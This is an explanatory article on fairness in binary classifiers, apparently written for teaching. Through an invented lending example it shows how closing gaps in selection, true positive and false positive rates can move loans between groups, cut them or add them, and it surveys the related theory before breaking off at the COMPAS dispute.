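# Who gains and who loses when a classifier is made fairer: selection, true positive and false positive rates by group

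## Three rates for each group, and the gaps between them

A binary classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into two classes. Banks use classifiers to decide who gets a loan, and courts in the United States use them to estimate which defendants will reoffend. Most classifiers learn from records of past cases, which can lead them to treat people of one sex, race or age group less favourably than others. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) found 341 publications on methods for reducing such differences.

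These bias mitigation methods usually try to reduce the gap between two groups in some rate, such as the share of applicants who get a loan. The gap can shrink because the lower rate rises, because the higher rate falls, or because both fall and the higher one falls further. People in the two groups would care a good deal which of these happened. The size of the gap doesn't show this, so we need each group's rates before and after mitigation.

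The favourable outcome is the decision a person wants. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), which introduces a software toolkit for measuring and reducing bias, gives examples that include getting a loan, getting a job and not being arrested. A classifier's two outputs are called "positive" and "negative", and positive here means favourable unless stated otherwise. Some studies code it the other way. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) uses two lending models that predict default, so a positive prediction is bad for the applicant and a high positive rate is a disadvantage.

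The privileged group is the one that the original model or data favours, and the unprivileged group is the one it disfavours. Both terms describe a group within a dataset rather than each of its members, so a privileged group can still include many people whom the lender turns down. A person counts as qualified if they have the positive label in the data, for example because they repaid a loan, though the record may be wrong. A group's base rate is the share of its members recorded as qualified.

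### One lender, two groups

In this invented example, a lender has 1,000 applicants from each group. In the privileged group, 600 would repay, and the lender approves 480 of them plus 120 people who would not. In the unprivileged group, 400 would repay, and the lender approves 240 of them plus 60 people who would not. Real lenders don't know whether the people they refused would have repaid.

Crossing the decision with the repayment record gives four cells, which together make up a confusion matrix. Each group gets its own.

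| | Would repay, approved (true positive, TP) | Would repay, refused (false negative, FN) | Would not repay, approved (false positive, FP) | Would not repay, refused (true negative, TN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged group | 480 | 120 | 120 | 280 |
| Unprivileged group | 240 | 160 | 60 | 540 |

These cells give three rates for each group. The selection rate (SR) is the share of the whole group that receives the favourable outcome. The true positive rate (TPR) is that share among the group's qualified members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is that share among its unqualified members.

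$$SR=\frac{TP+FP}{TP+FN+FP+TN}\qquad TPR=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad FPR=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

All three rates are higher for the privileged group. Its selection rate is 600/1,000 = 0.60, its true positive rate is 480/600 = 0.80 and its false positive rate is 120/400 = 0.30. The corresponding rates for the unprivileged group are 300/1,000 = 0.30, 240/400 = 0.60 and 60/600 = 0.10.

A group with a higher false positive rate counts as "ahead" here, although in most of machine learning this is an error rate and lower is better. An applicant who would not repay but gets the loan anyway has received the decision they asked for. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of eight mitigation methods on tabular data (records in rows and columns), therefore treats a high false positive rate as a sign that the model favours a group. The rate does not measure whether such a loan benefits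 the borrower.

The selection rate is an average of the other two rates, weighted by the base rate *b*:

$$SR=b\cdot TPR+(1-b)\cdot FPR$$

The approval rate is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.60 in the privileged group and 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.30 in the unprivileged group. So the difference comes partly from how the lender treats repayers and non-repayers in each group, and partly from the share of repayers in each group.

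### The gap measures

A gap measure subtracts one group's rate from the other's. Three are common, and with the privileged group (P) first and the unprivileged group (U) second they are:

- Statistical parity difference (SPD) = SR(P) − SR(U). For the lender, 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30.
- Equal opportunity difference (EOD) = TPR(P) − TPR(U). For the lender, 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20.
- Average odds difference (AOD) = the mean of the TPR difference and the FPR difference. For the lender, (0.20 + 0.20)/2 = 0.20.

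Some auditors divide one group's rate by another's instead of subtracting. American employment regulators use a four-fifths rule. Narla explains that a group's selection rate counts as evidence of adverse impact under this rule if it is below 80% of the most favoured group's rate. The lender's ratio is 0.30/0.60, or 50%. The rule is not part of US lending law, though researchers often use it.

The measures reflect different ideas of what a fair lender would do. A statistical parity difference of zero, or demographic parity, means that approval rates are equal across groups, whatever the repayment record. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected to this criterion and proposed two alternatives. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, so that people who pay back their loans have the same chance of getting one in either group.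 Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates.

Both parts of their objection to statistical parity apply to the lender. If its predictions were perfect, it would approve all 600 repayers in the privileged group, all 400 in the unprivileged group and nobody else. Both true positive rates would be 1 and both false positive rates 0, but the statistical parity difference would still be 0.20 because the base rates differ. Now suppose the lender instead approves 300 repayers from the privileged group and 300 non-repayers from the unprivileged group. Both selection rates are 0.30, so the statistical parity difference is 0, but no repayer in the unprivileged group gets a loan.

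The average odds difference can be zero even when both rates differ between the groups, as they do for that second lender. Its true positive rates are 0.50 and 0 and its false positive rates are 0 and 0.50, so the two differences, +0.50 and −0.50, cancel. Of the three measures, only the equal opportunity difference, at 0.50, shows a disparity, which is why *FairBalance* (2021) counts equalized odds as achieved only when both it and the average odds difference are zero. The toolkit of Bellamy and colleagues also offers a version of the average odds difference that averages the absolute differences, so that they cannot cancel.

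The sign of a gap also shows when a method has overshot and put the other group ahead, which absolute values hide by scoring +0.10 and −0.10 the same. The documentation of that toolkit, AIF360, defines each difference as the unprivileged group's rate minus the privileged group's, so the lender's statistical parity difference would be −0.30 there. *Reranking individuals* (2024) also keeps the sign, but Chen and colleagues take absolute values of all three measures.

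### Three ways to reach parity

There are three kinds of mitigation method. Pre-processing methods change the training data, for example by giving some records more weight. In-processing methods change how the model is trained, for example by penalising it when a second model can predict a person's group from its predictions. Post-processing methods keep the trained model as it is and change its outputs, often by setting a separate cut-off score for each group. Of the publications that Hort and colleagues collected, 212 use in-processing, 123 use pre-processing and 56 use post-processing (some use more than one).

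Neither where a method acts nor a target of demographic parity determines which group gains. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, point out that a classifier satisfies demographic parity if it gives the favourable outcome to the same share of each group, whether that share is everyone, nobody or anything in between. The lender could choose a selection rate of 0.45, 0.30 or 0.60 for each group.

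**(a) Exchange.** The lender approves 450 people from each group. In the privileged group, 390 of them repay and 60 do not, compared with 300 and 150 in the unprivileged group.

**(b) Levelling down.** The lender cuts approvals for the privileged group to 300 and leaves approvals for the unprivileged group unchanged. Suppose it keeps the 300 privileged applicants with the highest scores, 276 of whom would repay.

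**(c) One-sided rise.** The lender keeps its decisions for the privileged group unchanged and approves 600 people from the unprivileged group, of whom 340 repay and 260 do not.

| | Original | (a) Exchange | (b) Levelling down | (c) One-sided rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR, privileged | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| SR, unprivileged | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| TPR, privileged | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
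| TPR, unprivileged | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| FPR, privileged | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| FPR, unprivileged | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| SPD | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EOD | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.14 | −0.05 |
| AOD | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Total approvals | 900 | 900 | 600 | 1,200 |

The statistical parity difference is zero in all three variants, so someone who reported only that number would give the same perfect score to a lender that moved 150 loans from one group to the other, a lender that cancelled 300 loans and a lender that made 300 new ones. Such reporting is plausible, because statistical parity difference was the most popular fairness measure in the survey by Hort and colleagues, used in 136 publications, and 45% of publications used only one fairness measure.

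The other two measures are also smaller in absolute value for all three variants than for the original, so every variant looks like an improvement on all three scores. Variant (b), in which no group gains anything, does as well as (c) on average odds difference and slightly better than (a). Mittelstadt and colleagues attribute this problem to researchers publishing only the difference between groups' rates, when they should report at least two numbers, one rate per group.

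#### The exchange, and what "zero-sum" means

In variant (a) the privileged group loses 150 approvals and the unprivileged group gains 150. This trade-off is zero-sum in the strict sense, because one group's gain equals the other's loss. In the loose sense, a trade-off is zero-sum whenever one group gains and the other loses, whatever the amounts. Chen and colleagues count the tasks in which each group's rates rose or fell, which is evidence about the loose sense, although their description of gains for one group and "corresponding losses" for another suggests the strict one.

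A claim that a change is strictly zero-sum must specify whether it is measured in rates or in people. Variant (a) lowers each of the three rates by exactly 0.15 in the privileged group and raises each by the same amount in the unprivileged group, so it is zero-sum in rates. In people, it is zero-sum only for total approvals. Among repayers, 90 in the privileged group lose their loans while 60 in the unprivileged group gain one, because the privileged group has more repayers. Unequal group sizes can also make the two measures differ. If the unprivileged group had 200 applicants instead of 1,000, moving 60 loans to it would raise its selection rate by 0.30 and lower the other group's by only 0.06.

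Variant (a) also reverses the true positive gap. Originally, a repayer had an 80% chance of approval in the privileged group and a 60% chance in the unprivileged group. After the exchange, the chances are 65% and 75%. An auditor who took absolute values would record that the equal opportunity difference had halved, from 0.20 to 0.10, and would miss that repayers in the privileged group were now less likely to be approved.

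The same reversal occurs in (b) and (c), and the formula for the selection rate explains why some reversal was necessary. The unprivileged group has a smaller share of repayers. If its true positive and false positive rates were both no higher than the privileged group's, its selection rate would be lower, provided the lender approves repayers at a higher rate than non-repayers. Equal selection rates therefore require at least one of the other two rates to be higher in the unprivileged group, and in this example both are.

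Of the three variants, (a) gets the most decisions right, 74% against roughly 72% for each of the others. The original lender got 77% right. Methods that close a gap while protecting accuracy tend to produce results like (a), because reversing the decisions the model was least sure of in both groups loses the least accuracy.

#### Levelling down

Variant (b) closes the gap by taking 300 approvals away from the privileged group, 204 of them from people who would have repaid, and leaves the unprivileged group as it was. In the extreme case, a lender that refuses everybody has no gaps between groups because all its rates are zero.

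The term "levelling down" comes from moral philosophy, where it names an objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of a government that ends inequality in public housing by abolishing public housing. Someone who cared only about equality would have to call this an improvement in at least one respect, but according to the objection it is not an improvement in any respect.

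Mittelstadt and colleagues use the term more broadly than the definition above. For them, a method also levels down if it raises the disadvantaged group but lowers the advantaged group more than that gain requires. Variant (a) could count under this usage, depending on the lender's budget. If the lender can fund only 900 loans, the unprivileged group's 150 extra approvals must be offset by cuts to the other group's approvals. If it can fund 1,050, those cuts were unnecessary.

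A report that groups are worse off should also specify what they have less of. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, used American census survey data to test a post-processing method that sets group-specific cut-offs for equalized odds. Accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points both in the population and in the worst-served group defined by race and sex together, which Tomar calls levelling down. The loss is serious if people need accuracy, as with a medical test. But accuracy and approvals can move in opposite directions. In variant (c), the lender's accuracy for the unprivileged group drops from 78% to 68% while the group's approvals double. Tomar's accuracy figures alone don't show whether any group received fewer favourable outcomes.

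#### The one-sided rise

In variant (c), the unprivileged group gains 300 approvals and the privileged group loses none. Welfare economists call this a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes at least one group better off and none worse off.

The definition covers only the parties one chooses to count, which here are the two groups of applicants and not the lender. The lender now funds 1,200 loans instead of 900, but only 100 of the 300 additional loans go to people who would repay, so the number of borrowers who fail to repay rises from 180 to 380. A gain for a group also does not guarantee a gain for each member, because a method that raises the group's total can still refuse some people whom the original model would have approved.

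A smaller rise shows how poorly gap measures register this kind of change. Suppose the lender approves 450 people from the unprivileged group, the same 300 repayers and 150 others as in (a), and still approves 600 from the privileged group. This is again a Pareto improvement on the original lender. Compared with (a), the unprivileged group's results are the same and the privileged group gets 150 more loans, yet the statistical parity difference is 0.15 instead of zero. A developer who picked the model with the smallest parity gap would choose (a), and the only effect would be to refuse 150 more people in the privileged group. Chen and colleagues conclude from their own experiments that measures of relative performance miss cases where one group improves without making the other worse off.

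Mittelstadt and colleagues made this comparison on real data, using the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark for predicting from American census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. The unconstrained model gave women the favourable prediction far less often than men. Enforcing demographic parity in the usual way raised the women's rate and lowered the men's, as in (a). Two other settings kept the men's rate unchanged. One raised the women's rate to match it, as in (c), and the other raised the women's rate only to the level it had reached under ordinary parity. Raising the women's rate all the way to the men's reduced accuracy more than raising it partway. The men's accuracy fell only under ordinary parity, the only one of the three settings that lowered their rate.

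## When one group's gain requires another's loss: the mathematics

A lender with money for only 900 loans cannot choose the one-sided rise in variant (c), which requires 1,200 loans. It can still reach parity through the exchange in (a) or the levelling down in (b). So whether one group's gain requires another's loss depends partly on how many favourable outcomes are available. It also depends on what the decision-maker wants to maximise and how well the model predicts each group.

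### A fixed number of places

Suppose the total number of approvals cannot change. Let $n_P$ and $n_U$ be the numbers of applicants in the privileged and unprivileged groups, and ΔSR the change in a group's selection rate. Every approval that one group gains must come from the other, so

$$n_P\,\Delta SR_P+n_U\,\Delta SR_U=0$$

As in variant (a), the total number of approvals is fixed, so one group gains approvals only if the other loses them. The changes in approval rates are equal and opposite only when the groups are the same size, because a given number of loans is a smaller share of a larger group. Moving 200 loans away from the privileged group lowers its approval rate by 0.10 if it has 2,000 applicants and by 0.40 if it has 500.

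Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) argue in *Resource-Constrained Fairness* that most real decisions involve limited resources. A university has a set number of scholarships, a clinic has a set number of follow-up appointments, and even a bank can lend only so much in a given period. They argue that under such limits, taking places from the privileged group is often necessary, and levelling down would mean deliberately leaving places unused.

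A cap on how many people can be treated does not by itself stop a decision-maker from making groups equal by treating fewer people than the cap allows. Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, give an example in which a programme can treat at most a certain share of the population. Treating nobody respects the limit and makes the two groups exactly equal. Their method first discards any policy if another would make one group better off without making the other worse off, and then picks the fairest of the rest. In the example, the first step leaves only policies that use the whole capacity.

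Goethals and colleagues also prove that, under a cap, helping the worst-off group as much as possible leads to equality. As long as one group is better off, the decision-maker can move a place from it to the worst-off group. This stops helping only when the groups are level. The proof assumes that selecting more of a group's members always improves its position, which is true if we measure position by selection rate or true positive rate. Someone who rejects equality as a goal in itself, and wants only to raise the worst-off group, would therefore reach the same allocation as a strict egalitarian.

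#### What the exchange costs the decision-maker

Parity under a cap means replacing some approved applicants with refused ones, who are usually less likely to be qualified. If the number replaced is a share *p* of all applicants, the true positive rate for the whole population can fall by at most *p/b*, where *b* is the overall base rate. In variant (a), the lender replaces 150 approved applicants out of 2,000 applicants in total, so *p* is 0.075. Half of all applicants would repay, so the limit is 0.075/0.5, or 0.15. The true positive rate actually falls by only 0.03, from 0.72 to 0.69, because many of the replacements also repay.

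The share of people swapped cannot exceed the share approved, the share refused or the smaller group's share of the population. Goethals and colleagues infer that parity reduces performance only slightly when a decision-maker selects almost nobody or almost everybody. When almost nobody is selected, however, a small loss can be a large part of the true positive rate. If a lender approves 2% of applicants when half would repay, its true positive rate can fall by at most 0.04, but it could not have been above 0.04 to begin with.

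Their experiments support this doubt. They set separate cut-offs for each group on six datasets and measured how much precision (the share of selected people who are qualified) fell. The loss was greatest at low selection rates for four of the six datasets. Averaged over all selection rates from 1% to 100%, demographic parity reduced precision by amounts ranging from 0.001 on photographs of skin conditions to 0.069 on photographs of celebrities. Equal opportunity reduced it by at most 0.014, since it generally needs fewer swaps.

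They then altered the Adult census data one feature at a time. The loss from making the classifier fairer shrank when they brought the groups' base rates closer together or made the disadvantaged group smaller. It grew when they added random noise to that group's data alone, especially under equal opportunity, because the other group's true positive rate then had to match a lower one.

All of these losses fall on the decision-maker, and they can be small while the privileged group's loss is large. If the groups are equal in size, the number of loans is fixed and the gap in selection rates is 0.30, parity lowers the privileged group's selection rate by 0.15 even if precision does not change.

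An organisation can avoid that loss by adding places. Matching the privileged group's selection rate requires $n_U$ × gap extra places, which is 300 for the original lender and would be 60 if the unprivileged group had 200 applicants. Goethals and colleagues suggest that adding places is often easier politically than asking one group to accept less. This formula does not limit the number of extra places needed for equal opportunity, which can require selecting an entire group if a poor model ranks the group's only qualified member last.

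### Why the privileged group often loses without a cap

Now suppose the lender can borrow as much as it likes and wants the highest profit. It approves everyone on whom it expects to make money, so it expects to break even on the last applicant it approves in each group. If a fairness rule makes it refuse a few more people, it starts with those near break-even and loses almost no profit. The next few are more profitable, so refusing them costs more. Raising a group's selection rate also costs little at first, because the lender nearly breaks even on the first extra borrowers, but it loses money on later ones.

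The simplest way to model this is to let the cost of each further applicant grow in proportion to the distance already moved. If it is 2*ct* at distance *t* from the best rate, the total cost of moving by *x* is

$$\int_0^x 2ct\,dt=cx^2$$

per member of the group. The constant *c* measures how quickly profit falls away. Moving twice as far costs four times as much, which makes it expensive for one group to do all the moving.

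To close a gap *G*, the lender lowers the privileged group's rate by *x* and raises the other's by *y*. It chooses these to minimise

$$n_P\,c\,x^2+n_U\,c\,y^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+y=G$$

Substituting *y* = *G* − *x* and setting the derivative to zero gives $2n_P\,c\,x=2n_U\,c\,(G-x)$, and therefore

$$n_P\,x=n_U\,y$$

The left side is the number of approvals the privileged group loses, and the right side is the number the other group gains. The two are equal, so the total number of approvals stays the same, even though nothing in the problem limits the number of loans.

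With 2,000 privileged applicants, 1,000 unprivileged ones and a gap of 0.30 between their rates, the gap closes if the privileged group's rate falls by 0.10 and the unprivileged group's rises by 0.20.

| How the lender closes the gap | Approvals, privileged | Approvals, unprivileged | Cost to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups move | −200 | +200 | 60*c* |
| Only the unprivileged group rises | 0 | +300 | 90*c* |
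| Only the privileged group falls | −600 | 0 | 180*c* |

If a lender has chosen the second row, lowering the privileged group's rate by 0.01 loses it 0.2*c* on that group. The other group's rate then has to rise by only 0.29, which saves 5.9*c*. A lender that cares only about profit and parity will therefore cut the privileged group's rate at least a little unless something forbids it.

This model is an illustrative approximation, and the approvals lost and gained are exactly equal only if both groups have the same *c*. A group has a low *c* if many of its members are close to break-even, so the lender can change many decisions cheaply. With different constants, the condition becomes $n_P\,c_P\,x=n_U\,c_U\,y$. In the example, if $c_P$ were twice $c_U$, the privileged group would lose 120 approvals and the other group would gain 240. If $c_U$ were twice $c_P$, the privileged group would lose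 300 and the other would gain only 150. The quadratic approximation is also least accurate for large changes, and a gap of 0.30 is large.

*Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) proves a more general result that does not need the square. For each group, it plots the most revenue a bank can earn at each level of the group's welfare, which may be its selection rate or its true positive rate. The curve is concave, and an unconstrained bank operates at its peak. If it must give both groups the same welfare, the bank would earn more by raising a common level that is below both peaks or lowering one that is above both, so the most profitable common level lies between the peaks. The group that started with lower welfare therefore gains or stays the same, and the other group loses or stays the same.

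This result establishes a trade-off in the loose sense, since it gives the direction of each change but not the size. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on tabular data. The proof assumes that the bank knows each applicant's true chance of repaying and can set a separate rule for each group. If the model has underestimated the unprivileged group's chances of repaying, the bank did not start with its most profitable rules, and approving more of that group could raise its profit.

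### Equalized odds and losses that nobody receives

Demographic parity requires groups to match on one rate, but equalized odds requires them to match on two, which can cause losses with no corresponding gain. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows why. It plots a group's false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate on the vertical axis for every possible cut-off score. A more lenient cut-off moves the group up and to the right. The better the model predicts repayment in a group, the higher that group's curve, because the lender can approve more repayers while approving the same share of non-repayers.

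Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point on this graph. Separate cut-offs let each group move along its own curve. But if one curve lies above the other throughout, they meet only at the ends, where the lender approves nobody or everybody. Hardt, Price and Srebro solved this by letting the lender randomise. Choosing between two rules at random can move a group below its curve but not above it. The shared point must therefore be within reach of the group with the poorer predictions, and the other group has to move down to it.

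In a hypothetical example, a lender approves 20% of non-repayers in both groups. It also approves 90% of repayers in the privileged group and 70% in the unprivileged group, where 70% is the highest rate it can achieve at that false positive rate. To equalize the odds at the same false positive rate, the lender can randomly select two in every seven privileged applicants, ignore their scores, and approve a random 20% of them. The privileged group's false positive rate stays at 0.20, but its true positive rate falls from 0.90 to 0.70. If the group contains 600 repayers, 120 fewer of them get loans. The unprivileged group's results do not change.

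The lender could instead choose a more lenient point on the lower curve, so that more of the unprivileged group's repayers and non-repayers were approved. The privileged group would still be below its own curve. Equal opportunity avoids this because the lender can match the true positive rates by giving the privileged group a stricter cut-off, which also lowers its false positive rate. If the curves cross at a point the lender likes, it can match both rates without randomising.

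A group can get fewer loans than another even when the predictions for it are better. In an example by Ben-Porat and colleagues, a bank earns 1 when a borrower repays and loses 2 when one defaults, so it approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above two-thirds. If we scale the example to 300 people per group, the first group has 200 people with a 75% chance of repaying and 100 with a 25% chance. The second has 100 people who will certainly repay and 200 who certainly will not. The bank approves 200 people in the first group and 100 in the second.

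The second group gets half as many loans, but its true positive rate is 1, against 6/7 in the first. To equalize these rates, the bank can either approve the first group's applicants who have a 25% chance of repaying, at an expected loss of 125, or turn away one in seven of the second group's applicants who are certain to repay, which costs about 14. The bank chooses the smaller loss. As a result of a rule meant to promote equal opportunity, the group that already had fewer loans loses about 14 of them, and nobody else receives them.

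This happened because a different group was behind on each measure. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the constraint cannot reduce the disadvantaged group's welfare if the same group is disadvantaged under both the regulator's measure and the borrowers' actual interests. The original lending example meets this condition, because the unprivileged group has both the lower selection rate and the lower true positive rate.

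### When a smaller gap leaves both groups worse off

*Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) shows that a stricter parity requirement can lower the welfare of both groups, measured by selection rate, whereas in the cases so far at least one group has kept what it had. The paper studies a linear support vector machine, a classifier that draws one flat boundary through the data and gives everyone on one side the favourable outcome.

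It is hard to train such a model under a limit on the gap itself, so many developers limit a proxy that is easier to optimise. The proxy in this study is the covariance between group membership and distance from the boundary. But an applicant's distance can change a good deal without changing the decision. Hu and Chen prove that, in some ranges, tightening the limit makes the model fit the data less well without changing any decision, even though the model appears fairer.

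If the developer keeps tightening the limit, people start to cross the boundary one at a time, some from refusal to approval and some the other way. Hu and Chen identify the conditions under which the next person to cross loses the favourable outcome and nobody gains it. In their analysis of the Adult data, both groups' welfare rose and fell as the limit tightened. Some of the stricter settings were Pareto-dominated by looser ones, meaning that they made someone worse off and nobody better off. A developer who always picks the tighter limit will sometimes pick one of these settings.

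The result does not contradict the theorem about the bank, because the settings differ. The bank had a separate rule for each group and had to equalize the groups' actual welfare. Here one boundary applies to everyone, and the constraint is a substitute for the real target. The proofs compare one limit with a slightly tighter one, so they don't show that both groups end up worse off than they would with no limit.

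#### When equal accuracy requires more errors

Liang, Lu and Mu (2023), in *Algorithm Design*, asked a similar question about errors instead of approvals. They wanted to know when a designer can reduce the difference between two groups' errors only by increasing both. They define a group's error as the average loss that decisions cause its members, for example the share of decisions that are wrong. An algorithm is more accurate if both groups' errors are lower, and fairer if the difference between them is smaller.

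Whether one group's gain requires another's loss depends on the information the algorithm receives. A group's best rule is the one that gives that group its lowest possible error. The information is "group-balanced" if each group has a lower error than the other under its own best rule. It is "group-skewed" if one group has the lower error under its own best rule and does at least as well as the other group under that other group's best rule.

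Their numerical example of skewed information has two groups, Red and Blue, and a test score of 0 or 1. Half of each group is qualified. The score is correct for 75% of Red people and two-thirds of Blue people, so following it is the best rule for both groups, with error rates of 25% and 33%. If the algorithm isn't given a person's group, it can narrow the difference in error rates only by relying less on the score, which increases both rates. The difference disappears only when the algorithm ignores the score and gets half of its decisions wrong in each group.

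If group membership is an input, the algorithm can equalize the errors less destructively by leaving Blue's error at 33% and deliberately misclassifying Red people until their error is also 33%. Liang and colleagues prove that whenever group membership is an input, every reasonable compromise between fairness and accuracy gives the worse-off group its lowest possible error. Closing the gap then only raises the other group's error, and, as with equalized odds, nobody gains from that group's loss.

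When information is balanced between two groups, a proposal that increases both groups' errors can never be the best choice, however much weight the designer gives to fairness. Liang and colleagues suggest frequent changes of address as an example of balanced information. For people with high incomes, these might indicate a move to a better job and good credit, and for people with low incomes, an eviction and bad credit. A rule that suits one group then does badly for the other, so the designer faces an ordinary trade-off between them.

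When the information is skewed, such a proposal can be the best choice, but only for someone who values a smaller gap enough to accept more errors in both groups. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment on dividing money in which 31% of participants had preferences of this kind, choosing a more equal division that left everybody with less.

The conflict arises because the loss counts mistaken approvals as well as mistaken refusals. If it counted only refusals of people who would repay, a lender could bring both groups' error to zero by approving everyone.

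### When better information helps both groups

All of these trade-offs assume that the model's information is fixed. If the lender learns more about its applicants, a group's ROC curve can rise, and people who looked unprofitable can turn out to be good borrowers. Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019), in *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness*, worked out what such an improvement guarantees.

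The analysis starts with calibrated scores, meaning that of the people with a score of 0.7, 70% repay. A refinement is a new calibrated score that can give different scores to people who had the same old score, as long as their average stays the same. If 100 people all had a score of 0.5, a refinement might give 50 of them 0.8 and the other 50 0.2. The average is still 0.5, but the lender now knows more about who will repay.

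Garg and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a lender can predict repayment perfectly for one group but gives everyone in the other group a score of 0.5. If the lender approves anyone with a score of at least 0.7, it approves all the repayers in the first group and nobody in the second, although half of the second group would repay. With the refinement just described, it would approve half of the second group. For every 100 people in that group, 40 of the 50 repayers and 10 of the 50 non-repayers would get loans. The lender makes more money and the first group loses nothing, which is a Pareto improvement. This requires that the lender can make more loans, because under a fixed cap the new loans would displace other borrowers.

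The proof covers any refinement of the score within each group. At every selection rate, the new score gives each group a true positive rate at least as high as before and a false positive rate no higher. For a fixed number of approvals, a lender does best by approving the people with the highest true chance of repaying. A refinement is at least as close to those true chances as the old score, so approving the top applicants by the new score cannot do worse.

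A group's selection rate does not change in this comparison, so any loans its repayers gain are lost by non-repayers in the same group, not by the other group. If the lender had randomly approved 50 of the 100 people with a score of 0.5, about 25 repayers and 25 non-repayers would have received loans. With the refinement, 40 repayers and 10 non-repayers receive them.

A lender with better information can therefore keep each group's selection rate where it was and earn at least as much as before. It can also give up less profit to reach parity, or reduce the gap further for the same profit. Garg and colleagues conclude that part of what people call the cost of fairness comes from knowing too little about some groups. The score must improve within each group, because a score can be a refinement for the population as a whole and still lose all its information about one group, as in an example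 they construct.

The theorem shows that there is an option in which neither group's selection rate falls, but a lender may prefer a different one. Garg and colleagues warn that the most profitable policy under the new score may benefit a group less than the old policy did, unless the rules set a minimum. A group's approvals can also fall. For example, if everyone in a group has a score of 0.75, the lender approves them all. Once it can tell exactly who will repay, it refuses the quarter who won't, and the true positive rate stays at 1.

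## What a higher false positive rate shows, and what it does not

In variant (c), the lender makes 300 more loans to the unprivileged group, and the group's false positive rate rises from 0.10 to 0.43. Chen and colleagues would count the rise as a gain for the group because more of its members get the decision they asked for, but a credit manager would see 200 more bad loans. We can connect these two readings by using the group's base rate to work out how many of the extra loans went to people who would repay.

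### Who received the added selections

Everyone a classifier selects is either qualified or unqualified, which is why a group's selection rate equals *b* · TPR + (1−*b*) · FPR, with *b* as its base rate. A mitigation method changes the decisions and not the test records, so *b* is the same before and after. The changes in the three rates therefore obey the same formula:

$$\Delta SR=b\,\Delta TPR+(1-b)\,\Delta FPR$$

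The part *b* · ΔTPR comes from qualified people. Dividing it by the whole change gives the qualified share of the group's net added selections:

$$q=\frac{b\,\Delta TPR}{\Delta SR}$$

For the unprivileged group in the exchange, variant (a), the formula gives 0.4 × 0.15 ÷ 0.15, or 40%, so 60 of the 150 extra loans go to people who would repay. The formula works for losses too. For the privileged group it gives 0.6 × 0.15 ÷ 0.15, or 60%, so 90 of the 150 withdrawn loans would have gone to people who would repay.

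The new borrowers' 40% repayment rate is half the 80% rate among the group's original 300 borrowers, so they are much riskier. But the lender is still choosing better than it would at random, since only 160 of the 700 people it had refused, or 23%, would repay. The repayment rate usually falls as the lender approves lower-ranked applicants. Moving from the exchange to variant (c) adds another 150 loans in this group, and only 40 of them, or 27%, go to people who repay.

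Some studies report all three rates but not the base rate. A reader can calculate it as (SR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR), which for this group is 0.20 ÷ 0.50 = 0.4. Rounding makes the result unreliable if TPR and FPR are close together.

*q* measures the net change, so it misses turnover. A method that approves 200 new people and drops 50 who were approved before has the same *q* as one that approves 150 new people and drops nobody, if the rates match. If one rate rises while the other falls, *q* can be negative or exceed 100%. It is then no longer a share, and it is better to look at the two rates separately.

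Suppose the lender makes 60 extra loans to the unprivileged group and changes nothing else. The rates depend on who gets the loans.

| Who gets the 60 extra loans | Change in TPR | Change in FPR | Change in SR | Qualified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 repayers | +0.15 | 0 | +0.06 | 100% |
| 30 repayers, 30 non-repayers | +0.075 | +0.05 | +0.06 | 50% |
| 60 non-repayers | 0 | +0.10 | +0.06 | 0% |

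The statistical parity difference shrinks by 0.06 in every row. The average odds difference also shrinks, even in the last row, where it drops from 0.20 to 0.15 although no additional repayer gets a loan.

If only the true positive rate rises, the lender has become better at telling repayers from non-repayers in this group. A lower cut-off would rarely produce this pattern, because some non-repayers also have scores just under the old cut-off. Better information could produce it, as with the refined scores that Garg and colleagues studied.

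If the true positive and false positive rates both rise, the lender has probably lowered the cut-off. The share of approved applicants who are qualified then depends on how well the score separates people near the cut-off.

If only the false positive rate rises, all the net added selections go to people whom the data record as unqualified. The method may be selecting poorly, or the group may have no qualified people left to select. A large difference in base rates between groups can make the second unavoidable. Souverain and Égré (2024) report in *Fairness Interventions in Classification* that 4% of people under 29 in the Adult census data earned more than $50,000, against 24% of people aged 29 to 37. Suppose a classifier predicts a high income for 24% of each group, as demographic parity allows. Among every 100 people under 29, it selects 24, of whom at most 4 can be true positives and at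 least 20 must be false positives. However good the model is, the younger group's false positive rate is therefore at least 20/96, or about 21%.

### Which label is the favourable one

These readings assume that people want the positive prediction. In the best-known dispute about false positive rates, the positive prediction is a high risk of rearrest, which defendants do not want. The dispute concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores this risk from 1 to 10 and that some American judges consult when they decide on bail. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrests, and treated a score of 5 or more as "high risk".

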